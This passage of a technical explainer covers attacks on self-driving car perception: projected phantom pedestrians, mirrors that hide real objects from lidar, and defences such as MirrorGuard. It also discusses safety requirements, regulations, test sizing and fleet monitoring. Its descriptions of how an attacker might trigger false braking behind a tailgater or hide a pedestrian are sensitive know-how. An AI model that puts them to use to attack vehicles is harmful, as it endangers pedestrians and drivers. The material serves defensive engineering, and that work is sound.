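The researchers also tried making the phantom brighter to defeat the third cue. At about twice the normal brightness, MirrorGuard still removed 89% of the phantom's points in the real recordings, and the simulated car still did not stop. With the brightness test switched off, MirrorGuard also removed 89%, however bright the phantom was, but it then depends even more on the assumption that the flat surface is opaque.

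### The cost of holding data back

MirrorGuard needs time to confirm a phantom, so it holds back all points in directions covered by a suspected mirror. These points reach Autoware up to 0.73 s after the scan, compared with 0.13 s for the others. On the real recordings, MirrorGuard held back about 5% of each scan on average.

A real pedestrian who walks in front of a suspected mirror is also in those directions. In the running case, the car travels another 8.3 m during the extra 0.6 s. If the pedestrian is 40 m away, the car can still stop in time. If the pedestrian appears 14 m ahead and the car relies on its lidar alone, the delay means it hits them at about 36 km/h instead of stopping, with roughly a one-in-four risk of serious or fatal injury. An attacker might be able to cause this delay just by placing a shiny board beside a crossing.

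The hold brings only a small benefit. In the real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom's points with the hold and would have removed 94.92% without it. An engineer worried about hiding attacks could reasonably drop the hold, or release the held points early whenever another sensor detects something in the same place.

### Limiting what a veto may cancel

Any check that can veto a detection could be used to hide a real object. Engineers should therefore state how often each check wrongly cancels the detection of a real person, both in ordinary driving and when someone is trying to cause that error. They should also limit which detections each check may cancel.

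A sensible limit is to let a veto overrule only the sensor whose error it can account for. A GhostBusters veto can account for a camera reporting a person who isn't there, but not for a lidar measuring a solid body in the same place. MirrorGuard already follows this principle in part, because it deletes lidar points but leaves camera and radar data unchanged.

The table shows the effect for a car that brakes when any one of three sensors reports an object. It uses the 1% error rates from the voting example and adds a hypothetical veto that cancels 1% of detections of real objects and 90% of false detections, independently of the sensors.

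| Power of the veto | Harmless candidates braked for | Real objects missed | What a phantom must do | What hiding must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3% | 0.0001% | Fool one sensor | Blind all three sensors |
| May cancel any detection | 0.3% | 1% | Fool one sensor and the veto | Trigger the veto |
| May cancel a detection only if one sensor alone reports it | 0.3% | 0.0004% | Fool one sensor and the veto, or fool two sensors | Blind all three sensors, or blind two and trigger the veto |

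With an unrestricted veto, the car misses 10,000 times as many real objects as with no veto. The restricted veto prevents nearly as many false brakings, but the car misses only four times as many real objects as with no veto. The restricted veto cannot override a detection by two or more sensors, and at least two of the three sensors detect nearly every real pedestrian.

This is only as reliable as the sensors. If darkness blinds the camera and an attacker blinds the lidar, only the radar is left, and the veto can overrule it again. The car could switch the veto off when it knows that a sensor is working badly, but then a phantom would have to fool only one of the remaining sensors.

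### Cancelling the detection or softening the braking

A check can flag a suspected phantom without cancelling the detection. In *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, GhostBusters sends a warning to the car's decision-making module, which uses it as one more input. The car could therefore brake gently for a suspected phantom instead of ignoring it.

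The table compares the options in the running case when the check has marked a shape as a phantom. The figures are illustrative and ignore brake lag. Gentle braking means braking at 3 m/s² all the way to the shape.

| Response to the warning | Real pedestrian 40 m ahead | Real pedestrian 20 m ahead | Phantom 20 m ahead, follower one second behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the warning and brake fully | No impact | No impact | Rear impact at about 46 km/h |
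| Brake gently | No impact | Impact at about 31 km/h | No crash; the car passes the phantom at about 31 km/h |
| Cancel the detection | Impact at 50 km/h | Impact at 50 km/h | No effect |

If the check mistakes a real pedestrian for a phantom at 40 m, gentle braking still prevents injury. At 20 m, it lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from just over half to just under a fifth. A check that only softens the braking could therefore be wrong about real people almost three times as often as one that cancels detections, without increasing the number of serious or fatal injuries at that distance. The drawback is that the car slows for phantoms that a veto would have removed.

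Softening is harder to add to an existing car than deletion. Because MirrorGuard deletes points before the rest of the software receives them, it works without any change to the detector or planner. But the planner can't distinguish an empty road from one where the filter has just deleted something. If the filter marked suspicious points instead of deleting them, the planner could slow down for them, but the manufacturer would have to redesign the planner to use the marks.

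A softened response can also become a veto if it lasts too long. At 20 m, the car can brake gently for only about one second before it must brake fully. If the phantom warning still limits braking after that, the car will hit a real pedestrian. The engineer could let the warning limit braking only if another sensor finds open road where the shape appears to be. Without that evidence, the car should brake fully. Someone hiding a pedestrian would then have to both trigger the phantom check and fool that sensor, perhaps with a mirror.

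## Writing the tolerances as requirements and testing them

A requirement has to state what the whole car must achieve, in a form that a test could show to be false. "With another car one second behind, at most one phantom attempt in 20 may cause a rear-end crash" meets this standard once everyone agrees on what counts as an attempt, while "The car shall rarely brake for phantoms" is too vague to test. Ordinary errors need a limit per hour of driving, but attacks need one per attempt because nobody knows how many attempts there will be.

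### From perception errors to crashes

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, link a car's perception errors to its crashes. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. Their model adds two products:

crash rate = (rate of false detections × chance that needless braking causes a crash) + (rate of missed detections × chance that not braking causes a crash)

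Errors in distance and speed also count if they change the car's decision. Overestimating the distance to an object belongs with the misses. For a vehicle ahead, this error matters when the real distance is shorter than the safe distance but the reported distance is longer.

The study applies the model to German motorways, which had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres in 2019, or about one per 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. Oboril and colleagues suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, which they round to one severe collision per 1 million to 10 million hours. This target covers collisions from every cause, so perception errors can account for only some of the collisions it allows.

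The paper uses 150 hours of drone recordings to estimate how often a miss would matter. Drivers were close behind a slower or braking vehicle 31% of the time at 80–100 km/h, 18% at 100–130 km/h and 12% at 130–180 km/h. The average, weighted by time spent at each speed, is 19.9%. (The text gives 0.176 at one point, but the results use 0.199.) If perception misses were the only cause of crashes, a limit of one collision per million hours would allow one severe miss every 200,000 hours.

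Multiplying two averages is correct only if errors and dangerous situations occur independently. Suppose a car spends half its time in dense traffic, where it has a close follower 35% of the time and makes three false detections per 1,000 hours. In the other half, it has a close follower 5% of the time and makes one false detection per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the averages, 20% and two, gives 0.4 dangerous false detections per 1,000 hours, but the true figure is 0.55. Splitting the driving by speed and road type, as Oboril and colleagues recommend, reduces this error but takes more data. Even after 150 hours, each new recording changed their distribution of speeds considerably.

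An attacker who waits for a follower removes the independence. The motorway study left out false alarms because, in ordinary traffic, they would have to last more than a second and cause sustained emergency braking to do noticeable harm. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm causes a severe crash only if the car behind is within 20 m, a gap of about half a second. Leaving them out is reasonable for accidental false alarms, but an attacker with a projector can target a car that is being tailgated or keep the image up for longer.

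The requirement also has to define what counts as one error. In a trial with a lidar detector from academic research, Oboril and colleagues found three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as an error, which gives 12 errors an hour and a severe crash about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once gives about two errors an hour and a crash every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their method gives one 500-frame miss the same error rate as 100 five-frame misses. For braking, an encounter with one object is the better unit, because the question is whether the car responds in time.

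### Dividing the limits among the stages

The table divides four limits among the detector and tracker, the phantom check and the braking response. All its figures are illustrative and based on the assumptions that once per 100 hours the car meets a person it would hit unless it braked, and that another car is one second behind it a fifth of the time.

| Requirement | Limit for the whole car | Detector and tracker | Phantom check | Braking response |
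| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary misses | One collision per 10 million hours, or 10 per million encounters | Miss the person or confirm too late: 4 per million | Wrongly cancels the detection: 3 per million | Too late or too gentle: 3 per million |
| Ordinary false braking | One rear-end crash per million hours, or one hard false braking per 200,000 hours | Report one false obstacle in the path per 2,000 hours | Lets through 1 in 10 | Brakes hard for 1 in 10 of those |
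| Hiding success | Car hits the person in 10% of attempts | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Phantom success, with a car one second behind | Rear-end crash in 5% of attempts | Accept 50% of phantoms | Lets through 40% of those | Brakes hard enough to cause a crash for 25% of those |

The shares for misses add up because a failure at any one stage is enough for the vehicle to hit the person, while those for false braking multiply because a false detection has to get through every stage to trigger the brakes. A phantom check that lets through two false obstacles in ten instead of one therefore only doubles the false braking, but a check that wrongly cancels 1% of detections of real people causes more than 3,000 times its share of misses. In the earlier example with three sensors, a veto that could overrule only a sensor reporting alone added about three misses per million, so it would just stay within its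 share.

For hiding, the sum also covers an attacker who attacks all three stages at once. For phantoms, each percentage has to be measured on the phantoms that passed the previous stage. If the half that fool the detector are the most realistic ones, they may also fool the check every time, which would raise the total from 5% to 12.5%. An engineer who tests each stage on different phantoms and multiplies the results would miss this increase.

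The limits also restrict each other. In the score example, a threshold of 1.42 (rounded to 1.4 earlier) kept the success rate of hiding attacks at about 6%, but the car accepted 72% of phantoms. With the other two shares unchanged, 7% of phantom attempts would cause a crash. The engineer could tighten the check until it lets through only 27% of them, provided it stays within its 2% limit for hiding.

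A car that meets the phantom limit can still be dangerous where many cars pass the same attack. If each car encountered a phantom attempt once per million hours, a 5% success rate would add one crash per 20 million hours, which is small compared with the ordinary limit. But if 200 such cars a day passed a hacked billboard, each with another driver one second behind, the same success rate would cause ten crashes a day on one street. No per-attempt limit that engineers are likely to reach would make this acceptable, so the requirements also need to cover how quickly the operator notices an attack.

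### What the US and UN rules demand

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, is much stricter about misses than about false braking. According to NHTSA's response to carmakers' petitions in the Federal Register (2024), AEB must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target. Some of the pedestrian tests are run in darkness, when 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur, according to NHTSA.

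The standard has two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover a trench in the road. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars. In both tests, AEB must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to whatever braking the driver applies. This is a sensible limit on harm, because if a car braked at just under 0.25 g and the driver behind reacted after 1.75 s and could brake at 8 m/s², a 22 m gap between them would shrink by about 5 m.

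Neither test involves a phantom, so a car could pass both and still stop for every projected pedestrian. Two scenarios also can't show how often a car brakes unnecessarily in ordinary driving.

The collision tests don't measure when the car starts to brake either. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define an "imminent" collision, but the agency instead removed the word from the performance test for a vehicle ahead, to make clear that the test does not assess timing. A car can therefore pass the tests, which include no following car, by braking as late and as hard as possible, even though that is the worst response for a driver behind.

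Carmakers also asked NHTSA to pass cars that succeeded in five runs out of seven, and to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused both requests. A car that avoids the dummy in 90% of runs would pass a five-out-of-seven test 97% of the time, but would avoid it in all seven runs only 48% of the time.

FMVSS 127 also requires the car to warn its driver when a blocked sensor reduces AEB below the required performance. The warning could reveal a crude hiding attack, such as covering a camera, but probably not the mirror that made a traffic cone look like open ground, because the lidar data showed no sign of a blockage.

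The standard is due to apply to most new light vehicles from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the US government proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal is open for public comment, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a change, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) pointed out in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* while the agency was still preparing the proposal.

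NHTSA's main reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also says in the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, that carmakers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. Two years earlier, NHTSA had argued that 2029 was practicable because one tested vehicle already met the requirements and much of the fleet was improving quickly.

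Carmakers object to the standard partly because of false braking. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the head of their trade group said the standard, without substantial changes, would make cars with AEB unpredictable and erratic to drive. He has an interest in a weaker rule, but his argument follows from the trade-off between the two errors. A carmaker that has to eliminate contact in every run with inadequate sensors can lower the braking threshold and accept more false braking, and the two false-activation tests would detect little of the increase. NHTSA is now asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which could support a limit on false braking per hour or per distance driven.

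UN Regulation 152, which covers AEB in cars and vans, requires designers to avoid emergency braking where there is no risk of an imminent collision. Its false-reaction scenarios include turning at a junction in front of a stopped oncoming vehicle, following a vehicle that turns off, driving round a bend with an object behind the guard rail, and changing lanes at roadworks. These are realistic causes of needless caution and cover a broader range than the US tests, but they all involve real objects that the car should recognise as harmless. The regulation has no scenario with a phantom object and sets no maximum rate of false braking.

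### What the ISO standards require

Four international standards cover different causes of the same two errors. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs although nothing in the system has failed, for example when fog causes a detector to make errors. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components.

| Standard | Unintended braking and missed objects | Attacks |
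| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Engineers rate the hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether people could still avoid harm. A worse rating brings stricter development rules. | Its hazard ratings concern faults, not attackers |
| ISO 21448 | Engineers look for conditions that trigger either error and show that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified | Leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards |
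| ISO/SAE 21434 | Either error can appear as the harm that an attack would cause | Engineers list possible attacks, rate their impact and feasibility, and decide how to treat each risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and argue that its remaining errors are acceptable | Concentrates on the AI's own errors, not on rating attackers |

None of the four sets a maximum success rate for deliberately induced errors. ISO 26262 sets some numerical targets, such as fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions, but these apply to failing components, not to a working detector that misclassifies a projection as a person.

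A projected pedestrian doesn't fit neatly into any of the standards, because no component has failed, someone caused the error on purpose, and that person never touched the car's electronics. A manufacturer can still include the attack in its cybersecurity analysis and rate it as easy and potentially harmful. But a feasibility rating of "high" doesn't set a test limit on how many of 59 attempts may succeed, so the manufacturer has to choose that limit and be ready to defend it.

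### How many tests are enough

If a car causes harmful events at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when r × T is about 3, so about 3/r hours of testing without an event supports a rate below r at 95% confidence. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − s)^n. When s is 5%, this chance drops below 5% at 59 attempts.

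The table applies these formulas to the illustrative limits above.

| What the team tests | Limit | Test without an event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions from ordinary misses | One per 10 million hours | 30 million hours |
| Rear-end crashes from ordinary false braking | One per million hours | 3 million hours |
| False obstacles from the detector and tracker | One per 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
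| Misses by the detector and tracker | 4 per million encounters | 750,000 encounters |
| Hiding success | 10% of attempts | 29 attempts |
| Phantom success | 5% of attempts | 59 attempts |

A thousand test cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to cover 30 million hours, but less than a day to test the detector for false obstacles. Dividing the false-braking limit makes testing easier, because each stage only has to stop part of what reaches it. Testing gets harder when the limit on misses is divided, because at one encounter per 100 hours, 750,000 encounters would take 75 million hours, longer than testing the whole car would take. The team has to use staged, recorded or simulated encounters, or test the sensors separately and justify treating their errors as independent.

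A test that allows no events is also hard to pass. A car exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time, and a manufacturer that wants a 90% chance of passing needs a car with an event rate about 28 times lower than the limit. The team can allow for one event by planning a longer test in advance, with 4.7/r hours or 93 attack attempts instead of 59. Extending the test only after seeing an event would lower the confidence.

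The 59 attempts support a success rate below 5% only for the attacks the team tried. If all 59 use the same projector, figure and distance, the result doesn't cover an attacker who moves the projector or uses a brighter figure. Varying the conditions at random helps cover the attacks the team knows about, but no number of attempts covers an attack that nobody on the team has thought of.

When a team tries many attacks and picks the one that succeeded most often, that attack's observed success rate is likely to be too high. Suppose the team tries 20 variants five times each, and each has a true success rate of 10%. There is an 82% chance that at least one variant will succeed two or more times, for an observed rate of at least 40%. The team should therefore use the search only to choose an attack, then measure its success rate in fresh attempts.

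### A fix that passes while misses get worse

Suppose drivers complain about false braking, and an engineer responds by raising the threshold in the score example from 1.42 to 2.0.

| Measure | Threshold 1.42 | Threshold 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless candidates braked for | 8% | 2% |
| Phantoms that make the car brake | 72% | 50% |
| Real objects missed | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Hiding attempts that succeed | 6% | 16% |

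The new version does better on every test of false braking, including the attack test, but it misses nearly five times as many real objects, and hiding exceeds its 10% limit. A short regression test would probably not reveal this. With 20 staged pedestrians, the new version has a 63% chance of stopping for all of them, compared with 91% for the old one.

Testing with clearly visible, standardised dummies could make the change even harder to detect, because an upright dummy on an open track may score well above both thresholds. The threshold matters most for people who are partly hidden, far away or dressed in dark clothing.

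The reporting system adds to the pressure to reduce false braking, because drivers can complain about a car that brakes for nothing, as they did in the defect investigations, but rarely learn that it detected someone late. A team should therefore assume that any change meant to reduce false braking may increase misses, and design the test to find that increase.

A sound test would include the following:

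- Phantom and hiding attacks against the same build, with the same thresholds, calibration and sensor settings. Results from two builds could each meet one limit while neither car meets both.
- An adaptive attacker who knows the defences and can adjust the attack after each failure. This attacker should try to get real people rejected as well as phantoms accepted, which goes further than MirrorGuard's adaptive tests did.
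- A following car. It need not be at risk, because the team can record the braking and calculate whether a driver one second behind would have crashed. The calculation should cover several reaction times and a heavy lorry.
- Late and partial responses. The report should give the time at which braking began, the peak deceleration and any impact speed, since "contact" and "no contact" leave out most of what matters to the pedestrian and the follower.
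- Long drives without an attack, on roads like those where the car will operate, to measure ordinary false braking per hour.
- Repetition of both the ordinary and the attack tests after each change to a threshold, persistence rule, sensor or phantom check. A small change may justify a smaller test, but not one that covers only the error it was meant to fix.

It also helps to set the pass limits before testing begins. A team that decides 20% is tolerable only after seeing hiding attacks succeed 16% of the time has measured the car's performance without testing it against a requirement.

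### Monitoring after release

Testing before release can't cover 30 million hours or attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the operator has to keep measuring after release. For every hard or unexplained braking event, the car should save several seconds of sensor data from before and after the event, along with the location, the speeds, the deceleration, each sensor's report and the gap to the vehicle behind. NHTSA considered a data-storage requirement as an alternative to the false-activation tests in FMVSS 127, but kept the tests. Stored data and tests provide different information, and a car with a low overall false-braking rate could still have a serious problem at one junction.

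Clusters of false brakings are the most useful sign of such a problem. Under the illustrative limits, the car brakes falsely, at any strength, about once per 20,000 hours, so a city fleet of 2,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have about one false braking a day. If the fleet spreads its driving evenly over 20,000 short stretches of road, two false brakings on the same stretch on the same day should occur by chance about once a century. If it does all its driving on 200 busy stretches, this should happen about once a year. The operator therefore needs to compare the number of false brakings at each place with the number expected from the hours the fleet drives there, not with the city average.

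A cluster shows that something about the place is causing the braking, but not that anyone intends it. A steel plate, a low sun or the shadow of a bridge can do the same. Several details help to separate these causes from an attack:

- A shadow returns at similar times on sunny days, whereas a new billboard image or mirror starts on a particular date.
- A projection should appear in the camera data without a solid body in the lidar data. A mirror phantom should do the reverse.
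- An attacker who wants a rear-end crash will wait for a follower. If cars on that stretch normally have one close behind 20% of the time, but eight out of ten false brakings happen with one there, the chance of coincidence is less than one in 10,000.

This last sign is useful because the attacker can't easily hide it. Spreading the phantoms over random moments would remove the pattern, but it would also make most of them nearly harmless.

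Missed detections are harder to monitor, because a car does not record an object it never detected. The operator can work backwards from objects that the car detected late. If the car first reported a pedestrian at 12 m, the operator can run a slower, more capable detector on the earlier frames to check whether the pedestrian was already visible at 40 m. Reports from other cars passing the same place can reveal some objects that the car missed entirely. An increase in late detections after a software update would be an early warning that a fix for false braking had gone too far.

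The operator should decide in advance what a cluster will trigger. Raising the threshold at the flagged place is risky, because an attacker could create a few phantoms there, wait for the cars to become less sensitive, and then hide a real person. It is safer to slow the cars down or reroute them until someone has inspected the site. An attacker could exploit that response too, by using a projector to keep the fleet off a street, but this would only force the cars to take a detour.
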